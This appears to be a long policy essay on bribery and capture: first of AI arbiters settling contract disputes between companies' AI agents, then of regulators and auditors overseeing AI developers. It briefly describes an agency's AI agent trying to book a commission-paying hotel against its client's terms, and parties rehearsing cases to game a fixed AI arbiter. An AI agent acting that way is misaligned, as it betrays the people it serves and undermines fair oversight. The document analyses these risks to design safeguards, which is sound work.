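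Collecting records from several sources is safer. Suppose three unconnected firms each hold a record that proves the breach, and a firm earns a reward if it alone produces the record. The guilty company then has to offer each of the three more than the reward to keep them quiet, so with λ_f at 0.1, a reward of about 303,000 is enough, compared with 909,000 for a single record holder. If all three produce the record, no reward is due. This extends Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme of two auditors who can expose each other, and it fails in the same way if the firms collude. Withholding a record should also carry a fine, so that the firms can't profit from a staged exposure.

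The arbiter can't suppress evidence if the company that the suppression would hurt has its own copy. But a digital signature only shows that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, so a rigged sensor can still sign false readings.

### Fixed rules and the room for judgment

Tirole expected organisations to rely on rules when they could not trust a supervisor's discretion. *The Agent Economy* (2026) removes that discretion entirely by using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the payment and releases it on receiving cryptographic proof that the work is complete. The program serves as agreement, escrow agent and court, so there is no judge to bribe. But proof that a computation finished does not show that the result is useful to the buyer. The program will also enforce a clause that the better-advised party has added in its own favour without the other noticing.

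*Proof-Carrying Contracts* allows some discretion, but only on narrow questions. In its main example, a family's AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip for at most 2,000 euros, using only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When they sign the contract, the two sides choose the model and prompt that will produce the ratings. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the software blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The model then rates the hotel 5, which is below the minimum, and when the agent asks again, it gets the same recorded rating.

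Both sides can also use remote attestation to confirm which software is running. This would make it hard for a firm that hosts the arbiter to change the model's instructions once a dispute has begun, which rules out much of what a bribe could achieve. The parties still have to trust the program that checks the proofs, the rest of the open software, and the descriptions of what each tool does. Keeping the model unchanged also preserves any bias it acquired in training.

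A fixed model is also easier to rehearse against. A company that knows the exact model and prompt can privately test thousands of versions of its case and file the one that wins most often. The AAA already sells a Resolution Simulator that could allow a milder version of this. According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), it uses the same AI reasoning as the AI arbitrator, and one party can use it alone to try out a case. The human arbitrator limits how much a party can gain this way. Where no human decides, the parties could agree on a pool of models when they sign and draw one after both have filed their evidence.

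### Drawing the arbiter

Random assignment was one of the reforms that together made Gujarat's auditors more honest. If the two companies randomly draw one of ten unconnected arbiters after the evidence is in, a company that bribes one arbiter beforehand has only a one in ten chance of getting that arbiter. The largest bribe it can afford falls from about 909,000 to about 91,000.

That protection disappears if the company can promise all ten arbiters that it will pay whichever one is drawn, provided that arbiter acquits it. The company owes nothing unless it is acquitted, and software that commits it to pay could make the promise credible. The draw therefore works better if only the appointing body learns which arbiter ruled, because the company then doesn't know whom to pay. But this gives the company a reason to bribe the appointing body instead, so outsiders should be able to verify the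 draw.

In AAA cases, the AI system picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. A party may object on grounds such as bias, and the rules call for the arbitrator's removal whenever a party objects. They state no limit on the number of objections. Suppose one arbitrator in five favours large contractors. A random draw gives a contractor a 20 percent chance of getting one of them. If the contractor knows which arbitrators they are and can reject up to two other picks, its chance rises to 49 percent. The other side can object too, but it may not know which arbitrators favour large contractors.

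Side deals also depend on repeated dealings, so it helps if the arbiter has no memory of the parties and does not see their names. This does little to prevent side deals with the firm that runs the arbiter, which remembers its customers. The filings may also reveal who the parties are. Hiding names is harder with human arbitrators, because the AAA requires them to disclose past relationships with the parties, which they cannot do without knowing who the parties are. A separate clerk could check for conflicts before removing the names.

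An arbiter without memory cannot treat a habitual cheat more harshly than a first-time offender. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a system that records an AI agent's past conduct for future trading partners, and notes that the system fails if agents can return under a new identity. Companies could check the record before signing a contract, without the arbiter ever seeing it.

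### Who pays, and what the firm can lose

The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's administrative fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent pays the same amount only if it files a counterclaim. If one company brought most of the claims, it would provide most of the income, much as the mills did for their auditors. Both sides have to agree to use the AI arbitrator, so the AAA has reason to look fair to both when both are regular customers. This safeguard is weaker when one side writes the contract and the other just accepts it.

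Paying arbiters from a common pool would weaken the link between payer and arbiter, as the central fund did in Gujarat. If one agreement in 50 leads to a dispute and each ruling costs 2,500 dollars, a levy of 50 dollars on every agreement would cover every ruling. The draft *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, which specifies how AI systems could exchange claims, evidence and awards, leaves fees to the dispute provider and does not specify how an AI arbiter reaches its decisions. It would give the parties a tamper-evident history of the case, but would not prevent the provider from depending on its largest customer.

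Becker and Stigler's bond is a deposit that the firm would lose if it were caught in a false ruling. For each open case, the deposit would have to be 909,000 if every false ruling came to light, and about 9.1 million if only one in ten did. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reproduces a February 2026 post in which an agent announced a similar system of neutral arbitrators who put up collateral. Deciding who may take the collateral is the harder part, as it is with an auditor's bond.

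Under the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for anything they do in a case. This gives the arbitrator one less reason to be careful, but it also stops a wealthy loser from threatening the arbitrator with a lawsuit. If an arbiter instead posted a deposit that an independent body could take only for proven dishonesty, the arbiter would keep much of that protection, because the most it could lose would be known in advance.

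### When a safeguard against bribes helps an extortionist

If the companies promise the firm 909,000 for every breach it proves, a guilty company can no longer buy an acquittal. But if the firm can fabricate proof, the bonus also rewards it for framing an innocent company, which would pay up to 1,000,000 to prevent that.

The companies could pay the same amount for either verdict, if an independent recheck confirms it. The idea comes from Gujarat, where auditors' pay depended on accuracy instead of on how many violations they found. The recheck requires a checker that doesn't share the arbiter's errors. Otherwise the firm will train its model to agree with the checker.

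The party claiming injury may offer the bribe, since it receives the penalty. If half of the penalty went to a fund that neither side controls, the most the firm could receive from that party for a false conviction would fall from 909,000 to 455,000. But a genuine victim would then receive only half the compensation and have less reason to look for breaches.

Khalil and colleagues derive a contract that prevents both bribery and extortion when the supervisor and agent can forge evidence together. It pays the agent as much when the supervisor finds nothing as when the supervisor proves that the agent worked hard, so the supervisor gains nothing by threatening to hide favourable evidence. The equivalent for an AI arbiter is a rule that it penalises nobody without proof of a breach.

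This contract needs an accurate supervisor. Suppose hard work visibly succeeds 70 percent of the time and shirking never does. The principal sends the supervisor only after a failure, and pays the agent unless the supervisor proves that it shirked. A hard worker fails, and so collects this payment, 30 percent of the time. A shirker always fails, and collects the payment 40 percent of the time if the supervisor finds the truth 60 percent of the time, so the payment rewards shirking. The supervisor has to find the truth more than 70 percent of the time to be worth using. Likewise, an arbiter that needs proof before it can impose a penalty does little good if its records miss most breaches.

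Under the rule, the firm could also threaten to hide the proof of a breach, which would cost the victim 1,000,000 in compensation. The victim's best defence is to keep a copy of the evidence, as long as someone else will look at it.

Khalil and colleagues' case for tolerating some bribery is weaker for an arbiter, because a bought acquittal also takes 1,000,000 from the other company. Under random assignment, a company can't dismiss the arbiter it draws, so it needs somewhere to report a demand for money and a way to have the arbiter replaced. Someone other than the company should judge whether the complaint is genuine.

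### Appeals and published reasons

An appeal protects against both dangers, unless the same model hears it. If appeals reverse half of all false rulings, a bought acquittal is worth only 500,000 to the guilty company, and at most 455,000 can reach the firm. An innocent company also has less reason to pay to avoid a false conviction.

The AAA's rules allow almost no appeal within the process. For ten business days after an award, a party can ask the human arbitrator to fix a clerical or calculation error, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision. A court may still set an award aside. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance in an award without obvious mistakes.

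According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties to a case can correct the AI system's summaries of it but never see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. A corrupt human arbitrator could therefore reverse a sound draft without the parties noticing. An arbitrator who signed every draft would leave the decision to the system. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er warns against such automatic approval and wants arbitrators to edit the system's reasoning. Releasing the draft along with the award would let the parties see what the arbitrator changed.

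Appeals also take time, and AI agents can spend money much faster than people can review the spending. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends agreeing in advance on arbitrators, standards of evidence and a cancellation period for large commitments, but acknowledges that this works only at human speed. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes keeping an AI agent's fee in escrow until an evaluator or arbiter has judged the work. Extending the escrow until any appeal is over would make a bad ruling reversible, though a seller short of cash might then accept an unfair settlement to get paid sooner.

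Appeals are less useful when rulings are small, because few companies would spend $10,000 to recover $10,000. The levy could instead pay for someone to recheck a random share of small rulings.

Published reasons are a limited check on bias, because AI judges seldom mention the labels that sway them. Published results may reveal more, but it can take years. If a company that should win half of its 200 cases a year wins 55 percent, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 9 percent of the time. After four years at that rate, that probability falls to about 0.3 percent. The AAA keeps case materials confidential, which protects the parties' business secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to notice such a pattern.

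An inspector can run a faster test on an AI arbiter by giving it the same case with the companies' names swapped and seeing whether the verdict changes. This would hardly work on a human judge. For the test to work, the firm has to keep the exact version of the model that made the ruling, and the inspector needs a way to verify that it did.

### Rich and weak parties

If a company cares only about the case at hand, it won't pay more than 1 million for a verdict, however rich it is. But a large company may have the same clause in 20 contracts of similar value. If other arbiters will follow the first ruling, the company has 20 million at stake, and the firm would have to gain about 18 million from honesty. A bonus based on the penalty in a single case would be far too small. Publishing reasons makes this worse if it encourages arbiters to follow one another. The parties could agree that no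 ruling binds later ones, but rulings would then be less consistent.

A richer company can also afford a better AI advocate. In the persuasion experiments, AI lost its advantage over practised human debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. That suggests limiting the length of submissions, or giving both sides the same model to argue their case. Neither measure would stop the richer company from finding better evidence.

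Even an honest arbiter could bankrupt a small company by mistake. If the company owns $50,000, a mistaken penalty of $1,000,000 would ruin it, while a large company might hardly notice the loss. A corrupt arbiter could demand everything the small company has. The parties can limit the penalty to what each has placed in escrow, but a penalty of $50,000 deters only small breaches. They would then have to trade in smaller steps, so that neither can gain much by cheating on any one step.

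Khalil and colleagues find that extortion is less of a problem for an agent with good alternatives. A party that can refuse the AI arbitrator and still have an ordinary arbitration has a good alternative. Buyers under the Legal Context Protocol may have less choice. The AAA describes the protocol as letting the parties choose how to resolve disputes, but under the protocol's *The Standard*, the seller publishes the file that points to its terms. A small buyer's AI agent can read those terms, including any clause that names an arbiter, before it pays, but may be unable to change them. The seller would then choose the arbiter, as the mills in Gujarat chose their auditors.

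## Regulators and auditors of AI companies

A company that develops AI systems can gain some control over the people who oversee it, as a seller does when its terms name the arbiter. The company is the agent, and the supervisor may be a regulatory agency, a government testing institute or a private auditor. The principal is the legislature, or the public it represents. All of these are human institutions, so money, careers and status can sway them.

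### A few companies with a lot at stake

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so they can organise easily. They also hold most of the relevant knowledge. Nobody can recheck a claim about an unreleased model unless its developer grants access, whereas in Gujarat an engineer with a sampling kit could recheck a mill's chimney emissions. People with the expertise to make good use of access to a model often work for the developers, or may want to later.

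Other features of the industry should make capture harder. The companies are rivals, and some would gain from rules that hurt others. Their opponents are also better organised than the consumers in Stigler's account. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose income AI may threaten, and these are some of the strongest lobbies in American politics.

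Many members of the public also comment on AI policy. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 American federal notices about AI, and more than 8,000 were short notes from individuals. Some people sent nearly identical letters objecting that companies had trained AI systems on artists' work without permission. But earlier research found that such mass letters have little measurable effect on final rules.

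Rivalry protects the public only on issues where the rivals want different things. Two developers may disagree about which of them a rule should cover while both prefer a regulator that knows little about how they train their models. Similarly, Laffont and Tirole describe a polluting firm and its environmentalist neighbours who both gain from keeping Congress uninformed.

### What the experts saw

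*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first systematic study of capture in AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews with specialists from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The study counts industry influence as capture only if it leads to policy that goes against the public interest.

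In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. For example, companies tell officials that regulation would cost the United States its lead over China, or they publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for any law. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Ten mentioned influence through academics, who often need a company's money or computing power for their research. Nine mentioned control of information, and one expert noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Status and the media came up in seven each. One expert thought that elected officials echo technology executives because they want to be near someone "cool".

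Money for politicians came up less often. Four experts called donations and gifts important. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of the experts said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites a count showing that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. In 2023, 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI worked for industry, and 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

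The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Two cited Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act. Others saw no major problem yet. One expected more people to move between government and AI companies once rules exist, because a company's survival could depend on how an agency interprets a single line of law. If so, AI companies would gain directly from a lenient official, as patent law firms did when they hired lenient examiners. Their incentives would differ from those of the law firms that defended clients against the SEC, which hired tough SEC lawyers.

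Very little of this looks like a side contract. Wei and colleagues left bribes out of their discussion as less relevant to the United States, and most of the channels that worried the experts work by changing what officials know or whom they admire. A bonus for honest reporting would do little to counter those channels. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in government and civil society, finding non-industry funding for AI research, and tightening disclosure and ethics rules.

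The interview counts are a rough guide to how much each channel changes policy, because they show only how many experts mentioned it. The interviewer also showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so easily recognised channels may have been mentioned more often. The experts were watching the companies from outside and might easily have missed a private understanding. They also disagreed about what the public interest requires. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only harm prevention came up in more than seven interviews.

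Most of them did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and the study warns against saying so while the debate continues. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed and describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, critics would have to show that companies had captured a particular rule.

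### What companies put in writing

Public comments are one of the few places outsiders can see what companies tell regulators. An American agency that proposes a rule must usually invite and consider written comments. Tran and colleagues examined whether companies use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, as Wagner's idea of information capture suggests. They excluded very short comments, duplicates and a few other files, then used language models to find the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

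Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while the trade associations that often speak for them cited far more laws and government documents.

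Just over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work. Thirty-eight of them, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities, made 55 percent of these citations. Among businesses' self-citations, 64 percent were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 citations by businesses.

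The citation count is fairly good evidence that companies are not overwhelming agencies with research through public comments. It fits the interviews, where only one expert mentioned information overload. It is much weaker evidence about capture in general, because it cannot detect what a company left out. A company with a damaging test result would not mention it, and its comment would look like any other.

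The data also do not show whether the comments had any effect, because many of the notices have not led to a rule. Earlier studies of American agencies found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. If companies have that influence while citing less, it probably comes from something else, such as meetings, testimony or the agency's need for their cooperation.

### Safety tests as a reason to wait

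Yew and Judge examine how technical safety work can shape regulation. Several AI companies have published "if-then" policies, under which they adopt certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. The companies describe these tests as rigorous, but they also call the science of testing "nascent" and use this as a reason for governments to hold back. In a 2024 letter about California's proposed safety law SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

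Yew and Judge see a loop. Because the tests are rigorous, a voluntary policy seems enough, and because the science is young, the sensible next step seems to be more research instead of law. The research then makes the tests look more rigorous. Companies also pay for some of this research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to a fund that gives grants to independent safety researchers, and Meta has funded university work on evaluations.

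The two claims are compatible. A test can be good enough to guide a company that is free to revise it next month and still be unsuitable for a statute. To tell a real objection from a delaying tactic, one could ask the company what a mature test would look like and whether it would accept a binding rule once such a test exists. Answers that keep changing would suggest that the company is trying to delay.

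Yew and Judge argue that officials who judge a safety measure only by its stated purpose will miss its effect on the law. They do not claim that the tests are useless. They compare the arrangement to the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated and so had good reason to rate those bonds generously.

Government testing institutes do not have to please a client in this way, but they have other problems. Yew and Judge report that the British institute, which tests models from the leading companies, has received financial support from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. These may be good reasons, but Parliament and the public then have to take the institute's word, so they receive only soft information even when the test produced hard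 evidence.

### Do safety rules protect the incumbents?

Some people worry that leading AI companies want strict safety rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. This worry applies Stigler's idea of control over entry to AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies already selling it. For the reasons Olson gave, Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

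Fixed costs give the argument some force. If compliance costs 20 million dollars a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of 10 billion, and 40 percent for one with 50 million. But the smaller company may not be able to compete at the frontier anyway. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. A year of compliance at 20 million dollars would equal 2 percent of the cost of one such run.

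A law can also exempt smaller developers, but the exemption may not last. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models as the technology gets cheaper, and will eventually reach companies that cannot afford to comply. He would apply the rules to the leading companies as organisations instead of to models above a certain size.

The evidence on what large companies ask for mostly counts against the argument that incumbents want regulation to keep out rivals. Only three of the 17 expert interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition, and most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Google, an incumbent, asked European legislators to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final text contains an exemption. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in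 private. A company that wanted to keep out rivals would have good reason to push harder for regulation in private.

Still, one former congressional staff member described a milder version that seems plausible. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because this costs it nothing extra and forces its competitors to catch up. Another expert said in early 2024 that developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, so they were not seeking protection from competition. That reason gets weaker as their sales grow.

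The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can also oppose a rule by warning that the regulator will fall under industry control. Wei and colleagues, too, doubt that some of these warnings are sincere. A self-serving warning may still be correct. But an industry strong enough to shape a safety law to its advantage may also be strong enough to prevent one, so the danger of capture does not by itself favour fewer rules.

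Dickinson would rely mainly on existing general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm. One advantage of courts over an agency is that a jury disbands after one case, so a company cannot build a relationship with it or offer its members a career. Ball objects that judges and juries without any expertise would write the first real standards for AI, and that a single bad ruling could set the industry back. He also notes that most such cases end in a settlement or a dismissal. A settlement often suits a company that wants to keep its records private, and the regulator and the public may then learn nothing from the case.

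### The case for competing private regulators

Ball argues against a central regulator because he fears it would be captured. An agency overseeing a complicated technology will find it hard not to defer to the companies' experts, even if nobody is corrupt. He is at least as worried about capture by other industries. If one agency can slow AI down, every profession that AI threatens has a reason to lobby that agency, perhaps for a rule that a licensed human must check the AI system's work. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a capable regulator, citing the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips but has old computer systems and too little money.

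In his proposal, a government commission licenses several private bodies, each of which writes its own safety standards. An AI company may choose one of these bodies to certify it, with an audit every year. In return, people harmed when a customer misuses the company's model cannot sue the company unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission periodically reviews the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

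He took much of this from Hadfield and Clark (2023). *Regulatory Markets* proposed that governments set the goals and license private regulators to compete at meeting them. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would cover.) Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators who need to sell their services to AI companies may help those companies cheat on the government's goals. They reply that supervision would become easier, because a government might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and would have several sources of data.

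That reply works for an industry with many companies. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government that licenses five regulators may have as many bodies to watch as before. Having several sources of data also helps less than it seems to, because competing regulators each examine their own clients, whereas Kofman and Lawarrée's two auditors examined the same firm. If each company has only one regulator, nobody else can contradict that regulator's report.

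*Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on incentives in regulatory markets, also predicts that many private regulators with overlapping duties would resist capture better than one public body. However, it does not model capture, and it warns that the reward for reaching the market first may exceed anything a government can offer an honest regulator.

Favours from a company could be worth more to a private regulator than its licence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose releasing a model three months early is worth 200 million dollars to a company, and the company needs a certificate to do so. If favours are worth half as much to the regulator as they cost the company, the regulator could gain up to 100 million. A regulator that earns 5 million a year and expects ten more years in business has only 50 million to lose, so the threat of losing its licence would not deter it even if the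 commission were certain to find out. Becker and Stigler's bond could make up the difference, but if the commission caught one false certificate in five, the regulator would need 500 million dollars at risk in total.

Ball's proposal has a further safeguard. When the commission revokes a regulator's licence, every company that regulator certified loses its protection from lawsuits, so a careful company should avoid a lenient regulator with careless clients. This helps if companies believe the commission will act. If the protection is worth $100 million to a company and a lenient regulator saves it $10 million a year, the company does better with the lenient regulator whenever the yearly chance of revocation is below 10 percent. The commission might well hesitate, because revoking one licence could strip protection from half the industry, including companies that did nothing wrong. The safeguard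 also gives all of a regulator's clients a reason to keep quiet once one of them discovers that the regulator has missed something.

A public agency avoids much of this, since no company can take its business to another agency. But a single agency concentrates the risk, because anyone who wins it over has won over the whole system. Ball's concern that threatened professions could capture the agency is fair, although they could lobby his commission as well.

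### Who selects, pays and dismisses the auditor

An auditor's independence depends largely on who selects it, who pays it and who can dismiss it. In the Gujarat experiment, the mills no longer selected or paid their auditors. The table shows who selects, pays and can dismiss existing and proposed overseers of AI companies.

| Overseer | Who selects it | Who pays it | Who can end its work |
|---|---|---|---|
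| Testers under contract to the company | The company | The company | The company |
| Private regulators (Hadfield and Clark) | The company, from a licensed list | The company, through fees | The company, by switching, or the government |
| Private certifiers (Ball) | The company, from a licensed list | Private funders, possibly including philanthropists | The company, by leaving, or the commission |
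| Government testing institute | The government | Mostly taxpayers | The government, though a company may limit its access |

The private schemes add a public licence to the first arrangement but still let the company choose its certifier. Ball focuses more on the certifiers' staff. He suggests making them sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would reduce individuals' conflicts of interest, but a certifier with three clients would still lose a third of its business if one of them left.

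A legislature could keep the private certifiers but stop companies from choosing among them. The commission would assign a certifier to each company for a fixed term and pay it from a levy on the whole industry. Certifiers would then compete for licences instead of clients. This would remove some of the benefits Ball expects from competition, because a company could no longer switch to a certifier with a cheaper or cleverer method. Random assignment would also achieve less than it did in Gujarat. If only three certifiers have the expertise to examine a frontier developer, the developer can try to win favour with all three.

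A less drastic change would let companies choose their certifiers but have the commission send a second team to recheck a random share of the certificates. This team should not sell anything to AI companies, and it would need the same access as the certifier.

Access is easy to overlook because it does not appear in a contract as payment. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a public early-warning system for AI and suggests discounting testers' hours on a model according to how much they can see. An hour with full access to the model's internal workings counts as one hour, and an hour through the ordinary public interface counts as 0.2. With these placeholder figures, 1,000 hours of testing through the public interface count as 200. A company that dislikes a tester could therefore avoid most of the scrutiny by restricting access, without changing the contract. A law that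 requires audits should also specify what the auditor gets to see.

An evaluator who works inside the company learns far more than a visitor does, but the risk of cultural capture is also higher. The evaluator may come to share the engineers' view of which risks matter. Fixed terms would limit this, as would a salary and a next job that do not depend on the company. Mehta proposes that groups of outside experts handle reports of dangerous capabilities. Staff from AI companies could take turns serving in these groups but would have to step aside from some cases, and nobody from the company that filed a report about loss of control should help assess it.

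The body that issues licences or assigns auditors would also become a target of capture. Five or ten licensed regulators would be a small group with a strong interest in who sits on the commission, much like the firms in Stigler's theory. Ball would give the commission narrow powers and fill some of its seats with people from outside government, such as academics. Interviewees named academia as a channel of industry influence in ten of the 17 interviews, so whoever appoints those members would need to know who pays for their research.
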